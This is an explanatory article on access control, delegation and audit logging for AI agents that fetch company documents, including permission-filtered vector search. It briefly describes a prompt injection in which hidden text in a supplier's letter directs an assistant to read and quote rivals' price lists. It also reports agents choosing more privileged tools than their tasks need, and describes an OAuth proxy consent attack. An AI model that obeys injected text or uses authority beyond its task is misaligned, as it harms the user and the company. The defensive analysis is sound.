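# Access control and access logs for the data sources of AI agents

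## What an agent may read, what it reads and what is recorded

Access control determines which people and programs may use which information in a computer system. Access logging records what they used. Computer scientists worked out many of the principles in the early 1970s, for machines that several users shared. Interest in the subject has revived because companies now connect language models to their contracts, mailboxes and databases and let the software fetch whatever seems relevant to a question. A company that does so has to decide what the software may fetch, and may later have to show an auditor or a court what the software fetched and whether a particular document contributed to an answer.

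### How an agent fetches information

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It uses patterns learned in training and the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. Unless a company trained the model on its own files, the model can use their contents only after other software copies them into the context window.

An *agent* is a language model together with software that lets the model's output trigger actions. The software offers the model a list of tools, for example one that searches the contracts and one that opens a file. To get information, the model produces a *tool call*, a short structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a search phrase or a file path. The software runs the tool and copies the result into the context window, and the model then produces another call or an answer. *Accelerating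 the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an agent may repeat this cycle many times. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents find and use external tools and data. A *knowledge source* is any store an agent can fetch from, such as a document index, a database, a file system, a mailbox, a web site, or a memory store that keeps notes from earlier sessions.

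For documents, a widespread technique is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. In the basic form that *Derivation Prompting* (2026) describes, software first cuts every document into short passages called chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and scores the stored chunks by their similarity to it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector c:

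cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The software puts the k highest-scoring chunks in the prompt along with the question, and the model generates its answer from that prompt.

Documents are split into chunks because the model that makes the vectors and the model that writes the answer can each take in only a limited amount of text. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) explains that engineers often let neighbouring chunks overlap so that a cut is less likely to split an important passage. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a company system that labels every retrieved chunk with its source article and its position in that article. Without such a label, a log could record that the system returned some text but not which document the text came from.

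The similarity score doesn't indicate who may see a chunk or whether the question requires it. A search for the top five chunks returns five even when one would be enough. Booth and colleagues leave plain RAG, which searches at a fixed point in the process, out of their project. They focus on systems that keep acquiring context as they work, where one result can prompt the next request.

### Access control and the audit log

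*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described access control as a matrix. Each row is a *domain*, a context with its own powers, such as one user's session, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the kinds of access the domain has to the object, such as "read" or "write". When a program in domain d tries to read file n, the file-handling software looks in cell (d, n) and refuses if "read" is missing. Most cells are empty, so real systems do not store the whole matrix. Some store it by rows and give each domain a list of *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tickets for particular objects. Others store it by columns and attach an *access control list* to each object, like the sharing settings on an office document.

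An agent that fetches documents needs a row in this matrix, but it is not obvious whose row it should use. The *principal* is the person, service or agent in whose name a request runs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If an assistant works under an employee's account, the log shows the employee as the principal.

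A matrix has no effect until some mechanism applies it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required three things of the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
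- The system always invokes it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

The report faulted GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, on these grounds. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

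An agent has two corresponding parts. The *policy layer* is the software outside the model that decides whether to allow a request for data, and the *enforcement point* is where that decision takes effect. The enforcement point may be in the search index, in a gateway that all tool calls pass through, or in the data store. A gateway that checks searches but lets the file-opening tool read the disk directly fails Anderson's second requirement.

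An instruction to the model, such as "do not open salary files", fails all three. Text in a fetched document can counteract it, and nobody can test a language model on every input. Training helps but does not eliminate the problem. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid using authority that its task did not need. In the training run they selected, the share of test episodes ending in safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that such training adds a layer of control but does not replace permission checks outside the model.

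As Saltzer and Schroeder state it, the principle of *least privilege* is that a policy should allow only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves an investigator fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They also say the default should be no access, because a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to allow it unnoticed. They want every access to every object checked, and are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since then.

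The *audit log* is the chronological record of such events. It can hold two kinds of entry for an agent's reads. A *decision record* shows what the agent requested, which version of the policy applied and whether the policy layer allowed the request. An *access record* shows which item the system returned, to whom and when. Either can exist without the other, because an allowed request may fail and return nothing, and a read that bypasses the policy check may leave an access record but no decision record.

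Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliably recording breaches could replace preventing them. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can take the papers, but the next user will see the damage. They doubted that the comparison held for computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the stored record of it. Their objection concerns *log integrity*, which means that nobody has changed or removed entries after the system wrote them. *Log completeness* means that the system recorded every relevant event, and protecting a log from changes does not ensure it.

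One of the open questions that Booth and colleagues put to industry is how to ensure that agents log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". If the agent's own software writes the log, the log's completeness depends on that software. The usual remedy is an *independent record* of the same events, made by a component that neither the agent nor its software controls, such as the data store.

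### One question, five sets of documents

Suppose a company runs a document assistant over a store of 10,000 documents. An employee in purchasing asks how much notice the company must give to end a contract with a supplier. The policy permits the assistant to read 400 documents for this task. The task needs 2 documents, the contract and an amendment that changed the notice period. The assistant requests 9 documents. The policy layer refuses 1, and the assistant reads the other 8, including 1 outside the permitted 400. The access log lists 7 of the 8, including that one. The answer cites 3 documents, and 2 documents influenced it. These figures count whole documents, however many chunks of each the assistant received.

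| Set | What belongs to it | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted set | Items the policy in force allowed the agent to read for this task at this time | 400 |
| Needed set | Items the task required | 2 |
| Read set | Items whose content the system returned to the agent | 8 |
| Logged set | Items the access log lists as read | 7 |
| Used set | Items that changed the answer | 2 |

The permitted set is usually larger than the needed set, because an administrator writes a rule for a whole folder or department before anyone has asked a question. The surplus is called *excess permission*, and a later section discusses it and ways to measure it. A permitted set can also be too small, so that the agent has to answer without a document that matters. A fixed rule cannot fit every task. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action by a packaged agent skill can be legitimate for one task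 and excessive for another. For example, an agent has reason to open the supplier's price list to answer a question about prices, but not to answer one about notice.

What the agent reads depends on its searches and on the access checks applied to them. A similarity search may return an expired draft of the contract and miss the amendment, so the read set can include items the agent doesn't need and lack items it does. The read set normally covers only a small part of the permitted set, but it can also include items outside it. Reading such an item is an *unpermitted read*. One cause is an enforcement point that uses an old copy of the permissions, the hazard that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

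The logged set is evidence of the read set, but it can omit documents the agent read and include documents it didn't. An *unlogged read* is one that leaves no entry, as happened through a fault in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Software that writes its entry when a request arrives will list a document even if the fetch then fails. An auditor who compares the log with the permitted set will miss any unpermitted read that the system did not log. To compare the log with the needed set, the auditor must also judge what the task required, because an access record does not include that information.

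The used set is the hardest to observe. A document in the context window may have no effect on the answer, even if the task needed it. Citations do not reliably show which documents were used, because the model generates them as part of its text and can cite a document that made no difference. In the example, the 2 documents that shaped the answer may not be the 2 that the task needed, and they may not be among the 3 that the answer cites.

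An answer can depend on a document that the agent did not open during the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a cached result can remain available after the right to read its source has ended. Suppose the assistant summarized a document last month and kept the summary in memory, and the document has since been removed from the permitted set. The summary can still affect today's answer, although the document appears in neither today's read set nor today's log. This complicates any *provenance claim*, a statement about which sources an answer did or did not come from.

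### Why agents make an old problem harder

An administrator can work out what an ordinary payroll program needs, because its code fixes which tables it opens. An agent differs, according to Zhou and Zhang, because its sequence of operations is determined at run time by the request and what the agent finds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as all possible programs at once, so there is no single function to fit the permissions to. According to the same paper, an agent typically has access to all its tools, even those the task doesn't require. In the contract example, nobody may know that the assistant needs the amendment until it has opened the contract and found the reference.

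The needed permissions also depend on the route. Zhou and Zhang write Π_q(g) for the plans that achieve goal g to a quality of at least q, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and G for the permissions that the agent currently holds. A well-behaved planner looks for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Limiting an agent's permissions to those its plan requires does not guarantee least privilege, because the plan may require more access than the task does. For example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or from a broader set of data that it sends to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the task can be done without them. Agents also do not reliably choose the option that requires less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios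 in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that many of the difficulties with agents, including broad access, have troubled identity management for decades, and that agents make them worse through speed, scale and unpredictable paths. An employee who gets the same question as the assistant also decides which files to open as she works, and many companies give her more access than she needs. But she reads slowly, can recognize a file that is none of her business, and answers for what she does. The assistant is as free as she is to choose which files to open, and it works at the speed of a program.

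A company can grant an agent broad access in advance, including access it may not need, or grant little and have the agent ask for more. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. Other designs narrow the permission at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes applying least privilege to the list of visible tools, each use of a tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned, and whatever the agent passes to another agent. For a document assistant, the arguments and the returned data matter most, because a single search tool may reach all 10,000 documents.

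Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". There is no settled method yet, and *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE, still invites comments. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards. This suits an agent that will buy something or send a message, since it can look before it acts. It helps less with an agent whose whole task is to read, because opening a document while exploring already discloses its contents.

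## Whose permissions the agent uses

A policy layer needs a principal to look up before it can decide on a request. When the request comes from an agent, there are at least two candidates, the person who asked the question and the agent itself. The choice affects what the agent can read and whose name appears in the log.

### Four arrangements

The comparison uses three sets of documents: U, which the user may read; A, which the company lets the agent read, whoever is using it; and T, which the task grant covers. A *task grant*, as Zhou and Zhang define it, gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions and within the limits of company policy.

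| Arrangement | What the data store sees | What its log can name | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | One account for all requests | The account | A, the same for every user |
| User's full permissions | The user | The user | U |
| Delegated access with a limited token | The user, the agent and the limits of the token | The user and the agent | U ∩ A ∩ T |
| Agent's own identity | That particular agent | The agent | A, set for that agent |

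A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The company gives the account read access to the document store and puts its password or key in the assistant's configuration. The assistant uses this account for every employee's question, so the store can't distinguish a request for the purchasing employee from one for the finance director. Only the assistant's own software can record who the user is or filter results by user. If the credential is a fixed API key, anyone who obtains it can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the store can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one that presents the same key. Sharing a service account does little harm if every user may read the whole store, as with a staff handbook.

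An agent with an employee's full permissions works inside her session or holds a credential with the same access. The data store applies the rules it already has for her, so nobody has to write new ones. But her name in a log entry doesn't show whether she or the agent opened the file. The agent can also reach everything else she can, including her own pay letters, even when she has only asked about a notice period.

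With delegated access, the agent presents a *token*, a credential that a separate server issued to let this agent act for this user with a limited kind of access. If the token identifies both the agent and the user, the store can log both.

An agent with its own identity has its own entry in the company's directory. The company can therefore tell it apart from other agents and withdraw its access without stopping them, which a shared account doesn't allow. This arrangement suits an overnight job that runs with no user present. If many employees use the same agent, however, the data store applies the same permissions to all of them and doesn't receive the user's identity, as with a shared account. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends combining two credentials, one that identifies the running program and another that shows the user has delegated access to it.

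The rule for delegation is an intersection:

permitted set = U ∩ A ∩ T

In the contract example, suppose the employee may open 3,000 of the 10,000 documents (U), the company has cleared the assistant for 1,500 (A), and the task grant covers 600 about suppliers (T). If 400 documents are in all three sets, those 400 are the permitted set. U prevents the assistant from giving the employee access she lacks. A lets the company withhold documents from the assistant that people may still read themselves. T excludes documents unrelated to the task.

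The arrangement also determines what counts as a violation. The assistant in the example read one document outside the 400 it was permitted to read. If that document was a price list that the employee is allowed to open herself, reading it would not have been a violation if the assistant had used her full permissions.

### One delegated request

The usual way to delegate access is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to data held by another without handing over a password. The Model Context Protocol builds on it. The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), belong to the version of 28 July 2026. If the contract store sits behind a server that follows them, the first request runs as follows:

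1. The assistant asks the contract server for a document without a token. The server refuses with the status code 401 and returns the address of a file about its access requirements. It should also name the *scope* that the request needs, a label for a kind of access such as "contracts:read".
2. From that file the assistant learns which *authorization server* issues tokens for the contract server. It obtains an identifier for itself there, unless it already has one.
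3. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. Its request contains the scope, the address of the contract server and a value computed from a secret that the assistant has just generated.
4. The employee approves the request, and the authorization server sends a code back to the assistant through the browser.
5. The assistant checks which authorization server the code came from and exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Somebody who intercepted the code would lack the secret.
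6. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The contract server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

The check on the code's origin in step 5 is one of six changes to authorization in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It guards against an attacker who runs one authorization server and tricks the assistant into sending that server a code issued by another. Agents are more exposed to this attack than most programs because one client deals with many servers. The check is incomplete for now because authorization servers don't yet have to identify themselves in the response. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the six changes is a new idea and that the protocol's main authorization mechanisms were already in place.

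If the assistant later needs a kind of access that its token lacks, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing scope. The assistant then requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one, to keep the access it still needs. The token therefore tends to gain scopes over a long task, and the assistant may keep access it no longer needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the assistant asks for every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the user and the authorization server should decide. This approach relies heavily on the user reviewing the consent screen carefully.

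Scopes are also a crude way to express T. *Authorization Architectures* observes that a scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents are relevant, how many reads the task requires, or that access should end with the task. In the example, "contracts:read" would cover every supplier's contract, though the question concerns only one. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can carry more specific terms, but something still has to translate the employee's question into them.

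A token whose scope allows reading contracts doesn't show that a particular employee may open a particular contract, so the server has to check that separately. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists relying on token scopes alone as a common mistake. It also warns that one very broad scope hides the purpose of each operation from anyone who reads the audit trail.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the assistant directly are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead of following these steps. An auditor therefore can't tell which of the four arrangements a company has just from knowing that it uses the protocol. The project's blog also lists a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets companies grant access centrally through their login system instead of having employees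 approve each connection.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that has broad rights and uses them for someone who lacks them. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database can get all salaries without stealing a password. The employee asks an assistant that has access for administrative work, and the assistant runs the query.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the case with a permission graph

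G = (S, R), where R ⊆ S × S.

S contains everything that can produce information, including users, files, databases, tools and the agent itself. R contains the permissions, and a pair (s₁, s₂) in R means that s₁ may access or influence s₂. User A has an edge to her own calendar and none to user B's. A confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

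The remedy is to allow access only when both the user and the agent have permission (U ∩ A). The data store can't enforce this if the agent uses a shared service account, because the requests don't identify the user whose permissions it should check.

When the agent sends information to a recipient, Siu and colleagues also require the graph to have an edge from each source of that information to the recipient. For example, if the assistant remembers a summary of a board paper that only the finance director may read, it must not give that summary to the purchasing employee. They note that current benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so such leaks don't appear in the benchmark results.

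The graph's edges have two meanings, which a working system would have to distinguish. An edge from a user to a file means that the user may read the file, and an edge from a file to a user means that the file's contents may reach the user. The graph also has no place for the task, so it can represent U and A but not T. The framework handles the task with a separate function that returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 otherwise. Siu and colleagues present this function as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, for instance by using a second language model as a judge.

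The task matters most when the misleading instruction comes from a document. Suppose a supplier's letter contains hidden text telling the assistant to open rival suppliers' price lists and quote them in its reply. The employee and the assistant are both allowed to read those lists, so a check of their permissions lets the request through. *Authorization Architectures* treats such an attack as a form of the confused deputy, in which the assistant follows untrusted text using the user's authority. Of the three sets in the intersection, only T, the task's permissions, could exclude the price lists, and it might not do so if its scope is as wide as "contracts:read".

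The term also covers an attack on the OAuth process. A *proxy server* connects many agents to an outside service and may use a single identifier for all of them. After a user approves the proxy once, the outside service may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register his own client with the proxy and send her a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that he can exchange for access in her name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the outside service.

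The same rules forbid a server from forwarding the token it received to a system behind it, so the server must obtain a separate token for that system. One reason is that if a server forwards tokens, the second system's log may attribute the requests to a different source rather than to the server that sent them.

### When one agent hands work to another

An assistant may give part of a task to a second agent, for example one that specializes in finding amendments. Authority should then shrink at each step, which the security literature calls *attenuation*. If P₀ is the assistant's permitted set, the second agent's should be

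P₁ = P₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ T₁,

where A₁ is what the company lets the second agent read and T₁ is what its part of the task covers. In the example, T₁ might be the 30 documents in this supplier's file, and the second agent would have no access to the other 370.

An assistant often doesn't pass on the user's identity when it calls a second agent. It sends a short instruction summarizing the task, and the second agent queries the data store with its own credential. The credential is valid, but nothing in the request connects it to the user. In effect, the second agent has a service account, even if the assistant used a properly limited token.

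The holder of a type of token called a *macaroon* can add restrictions to it before passing it on, such as a time limit, a task number or a single permitted destination. The cryptography prevents later holders from widening the access, but the data store has to understand the restrictions to apply them. As Zhou and Zhang note, the initial scope may still depend on a language model, and the cryptography can't correct a scope that was too wide from the start.

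Withdrawing authority is harder than narrowing it, because a second agent may continue after the first has changed its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that records delegations as a graph and lets an administrator revoke a single delegation. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorization to it remains valid.

The Model Context Protocol has no standard way yet to settle whose permissions an agent uses. According to its roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's rules are designed for a person with a browser who can give consent. They don't fit agents that work for an absent user or start other agents with less authority than their own. Existing servers use pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens as workarounds. The maintainers plan to work on agent identity and delegation, and they aim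 to publish the next version on 30 March 2027.

### Inherited permissions in practice

Companies already have permissions for their employees, so letting an agent inherit them is the easy choice. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey on how well companies manage those permissions. The survey comes from Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365 and so has an interest in finding poorly managed permissions. The 327 respondents were IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees.

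Of these organizations, 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Microsoft's Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand, and 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. At 41% of organizations, some SharePoint sites (Microsoft's shared document sites) were open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

Another 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, rather than those of whoever is using it. If an administrator deploys the agent and a junior employee uses it, the agent could become a confused deputy, using the administrator's permissions to do things the employee isn't allowed to do.

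Even so, 91% of respondents believed they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, and 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment. But only 4% could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding deadline, and a slow report can still be accurate, but a company that needs a day to work out who has access can hardly know it at any moment.

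Vendors usually answer concerns about an assistant's access by saying that it shows only what the user could already open. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a *Fortune* report, examines that claim using a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee write her goals and draws on a file about her dismissal. Microsoft says that Copilot surfaces only company data that the user has permission to view. It also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a guide to cleaning it up.

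The reply is correct about access rights when the agent actually uses the asker's permissions. The assistant in the sketch gives the employee no access she didn't already have, and whoever shared the file too widely made the mistake. The reply is wrong when the agent uses a shared service account without a filter or runs with its deployer's permissions.

Even where this is true, it ignores the effort of finding a file. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that designers of permission systems relied on that effort to deter curious people. An employee would have had to look for the dismissal file, perhaps for hours. An assistant can find it while searching for something else, so a permission that did little harm while nobody used it may now reveal the file to her even though she never looked for it.

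The reply also assumes that an assistant should be able to read whatever its user can. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarize emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. The users were entitled to read those emails, but the error bypassed rules their companies had set to keep Copilot from using them. In terms of the intersection, the emails were in U but not in A. A company may have good reason for such a rule because, as Zhou and Zhang stress, permission to read a document is separate from permission to pass its contents to another service.

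It is unclear how often inherited permissions lead to real disclosures. Bargury speaks of "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had it, but he gives no count and his company sells a remedy. In the Syskit survey, 39% of organizations had confirmed a security incident in the past two years linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in Microsoft 365, but the figure doesn't separate incidents that involved an AI tool from other incidents. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, since Microsoft describes it too. A company that can't review years of old sharing before it switches an assistant on can still limit what the assistant can reach by excluding widely shared sites until somebody has checked them.

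## Filtering documents by permission during search

Permission to use the search tool does not settle which of the 10,000 documents a search may return. Similarity search takes no account of who is asking, which *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls the relevance-authorization gap. For a question q from user u over a collection D, a secure search should return

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

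where θ is a similarity threshold and P is the policy's decision. The formula does not fix the order in which the system tests the two conditions. That order affects how fast the search runs, which permitted documents it misses and what the log can contain.

### How an access list reaches the index

A search index stores copies of documents. A program called a connector reads each document and its access control list from the original location, such as a SharePoint site. The indexing software then stores each chunk's text and vector with the document's identifier and a copy of the list.

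The list usually names groups such as "purchasing" or "legal" rather than individual people. When the employee asks a question, the search software looks up her groups in the company directory and sends them to the index with the question. If G(u) is the set of her groups and L(d) the set of groups on a chunk's list, she may read the chunk when

G(u) ∩ L(d) ≠ ∅.

The employee can read a document if at least one of her groups can read it. This test finds U, the 3,000 documents that she may open herself. To narrow U to the permitted set of 400, the search software must also apply the limits on the assistant and on the task.

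If the employee leaves purchasing, the directory reflects the change at her next search. But if somebody changes a document's sharing settings, the index keeps using the old list until the connector copies the new one.

### Where the check takes place

The simplest method, post-filtering, searches the whole index and then drops the forbidden results. Pre-filtering first selects the permitted documents and compares the question only with those. Some indexes check permission labels during the search itself. Others keep separate partitions for departments, roles or client companies and send each question only to the partitions that its user may search. A relational database that stores vectors can also apply *row-level security*, a rule on a table that the database enforces for every query, regardless of what the application requests.

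| Place of the check | What the model can see | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | Permitted results, possibly too few | Each result the filter dropped, if the filter records it |
| Before the search | Permitted results | The condition and the results, but no refusals of single documents |
| Inside the index | Permitted results, though the search may miss some | The condition and the results |
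| Separate partitions | Anything in the partitions searched | Which partitions the question went to |
| Row-level security | Rows the rule allows for the identity that the database receives | The query and that identity, in a record the agent does not write |

The entries in the middle column hold only if the labels are correct and the filter has no bugs. Row-level security also requires the database to receive the user's identity, which it does not if the assistant uses a shared service account.

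Post-filtering can give an auditor the most detail about refusals. A log entry might show that a payroll file closely matched the question and that the filter removed it. But the index's own log can include documents that the model never received. If the index returns 250 candidates and the filter keeps 10, the log lists all 250. Whether the other 240 count as read depends on where the filter runs. If the filter is part of the agent's software, forbidden text has already reached a program that an attacker might control.

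This may explain why two test results seem to disagree. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test by Namboothiri in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorized content in 86.1% of basic queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) examined the exact text that memory software gave to a model. Without a permission check, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained forbidden items. Three comparison methods, including a post-filter, produced 180,000 contexts with no forbidden items. A post-filter can therefore keep forbidden text from the model, as long as it runs before anything else uses the results.

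### The arithmetic of filtering afterwards

Suppose that each document in the contract example is a single chunk and that permission is unrelated to relevance. The permitted set is 400 of 10,000 documents, so any given result has a 4% chance of being permitted. Of the top 10 results, the filter leaves on average

10 × 0.04 = 0.4.

The chance that it leaves none is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

In about two out of three searches, the assistant would get no documents, even though 400 were available to it. To return 10 permitted results on average, the search must fetch 10 / 0.04 = 250 candidates. With 250 candidates, almost half of all searches still return fewer than 10 permitted results, and a 95% chance of getting at least 10 requires nearly 400 candidates.

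In practice, permission and relevance are related. An employee in purchasing mostly asks about purchasing documents, which she is allowed to read, so more of her top 10 results pass the filter. If she asks about a board decision, the closest matches are probably off limits to her, and the filter may remove all of them.

A test with few forbidden items can hide the problem. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, filtering before ranking found exactly the same share of the permitted evidence as filtering after it. But the post-filter fetched 20 items and there were only eight distracting items, so it could not run out of permitted ones. A permission check can also improve the results. In the same experiment, filtering before ranking raised the share of permitted evidence in the top five by 0.298 compared with a search that had no check, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

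Pre-filtering avoids the shortage. With 400 permitted documents, the software can compare the question with all 400 vectors and get an exact ranking. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) puts the point at which a specialized index becomes worthwhile at 2,600 to 3,000 vectors, depending on the data, which is well above the contract assistant's 400. In a store of a million chunks, however, 4% is 40,000, and comparing the question with each one takes longer than searching an index.

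### Indexes built around permissions

The usual index for large collections is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a layered graph in which each vector has links to some of its neighbours. The bottom layer has all the vectors and short links, while the upper layers have few vectors and long links. A search starts in the top layer and works down, moving in each layer to neighbours closer to the question. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates so far. The length of this list, the *beam width*, is typically 5 to 10 times the number of results wanted. The search visits only a small part of the graph, so it is fast but may miss a close match.

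Permissions interfere with this process. If the search skips forbidden vectors, it may lose the path to a permitted one. If it passes through them, it spends most of its time on vectors that it can't return. Han and colleagues measure the waste with an *inflation factor*:

λ = ⌈vectors in the index / vectors in the index that the role may read⌉

At 4%, λ is 25. A search for 10 results must look for 250, and a beam width of 100 must grow to 2,500. The authors fitted a cost formula to search times on their own machine for vectors of 128 numbers:

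cost = 0.0821 log₂ n + 0.1159 b + 2.3110,

where n is the number of vectors and b is the beam width. For 10,000 vectors, widening the beam from 100 to 2,500 raises the cost from about 15 to 293, or roughly 20 times.

Building a separate index for every role eliminates the waste but requires a copy of each document for each role that may read it. In the three collections that Han and colleagues used, this meant storing between 5.3 and 15.1 times as many vectors. Several earlier systems look for a compromise:

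- Filtered-DiskANN adds links between vectors with the same label, so that a search can stay near permitted ones.
- ACORN gives each vector a longer list of neighbours, so that enough links remain after filtering.
- SIEVE studies past queries and builds extra indexes for the filters that would benefit most.
- HoneyBee, which *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes, divides the vectors into partitions according to the company's roles. It uses a model of search time and recall to choose partitions that balance speed against storage.

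Han and colleagues fault HoneyBee for requiring all of a role's data to fit in one partition and for searching partitions independently of each other. Their own method, VEDA, starts from smaller units and works as follows:

1. It groups vectors into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. Documents for purchasing alone form one block, and documents for purchasing and legal form another.
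2. It copies some blocks into blocks with a narrower audience, as far as a storage budget allows. The purchasing-and-legal block can go into the purchasing block, since everyone in purchasing may read both. A purchasing query then has one block fewer to search.
3. It merges other blocks without making copies. This saves storage but can put vectors in a block that some of its users may not read.
4. It builds HNSW indexes for the large blocks and leaves the small ones for direct comparison.
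5. When a question arrives, it searches the blocks that contain only permitted vectors. The distance of the tenth-best result becomes a bound. It then searches each mixed block with the normal beam and widens the beam only if that block might hold something closer than the bound.

In the tests, the bound made the wider search unnecessary in at least 68% of visits to mixed blocks. A variant called EffVEDA uses a simpler procedure to choose the blocks. On a collection of a million vectors, this stage took under 4 seconds, down from between 77 and 1,339 seconds.

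The table gives results for that collection. Recall@10 is the share of the 10 closest permitted vectors that the search returned. The experiment varied how many questions resembled documents the role could read.

| Method | Vectors stored relative to the collection | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| One index for everyone, with filtering | 1 | Falls to 0.90–0.93 for questions outside the role's data |
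| ACORN-1 | About 1 | Below 0.40 |
| ACORN-γ | About 1 | 0.94–0.97 |
| HoneyBee | 1.1 (budget) | Falls to 0.90–0.93 for questions outside the role's data |
| SIEVE | 1.1 (budget) | At least 0.99 |
| VEDA and EffVEDA | 1.1 (budget) | At least 0.99 |
| One index per role | 11.4 | At least 0.99 |

Across the three collections, VEDA handled queries 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. Its advantage over SIEVE largely disappeared when users held several roles and could read most of the data. For any user who may read more than 80% of the collection, VEDA sends the query to one ordinary index with a filter, because that takes less computation.

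VEDA's own developers ran these comparisons on a single Apple computer, with artificial access policies and 100 queries per workload. They capped ACORN's neighbour lists because the rarest permissions would have required lists thousands of times longer than normal. They did not measure Filtered-DiskANN. The ranking may change with other data, but the recall figures show that a filtered search can be perfectly secure and still miss permitted documents. If it misses the contract's amendment, the log won't show the omission, because an access record lists only what the search returned.

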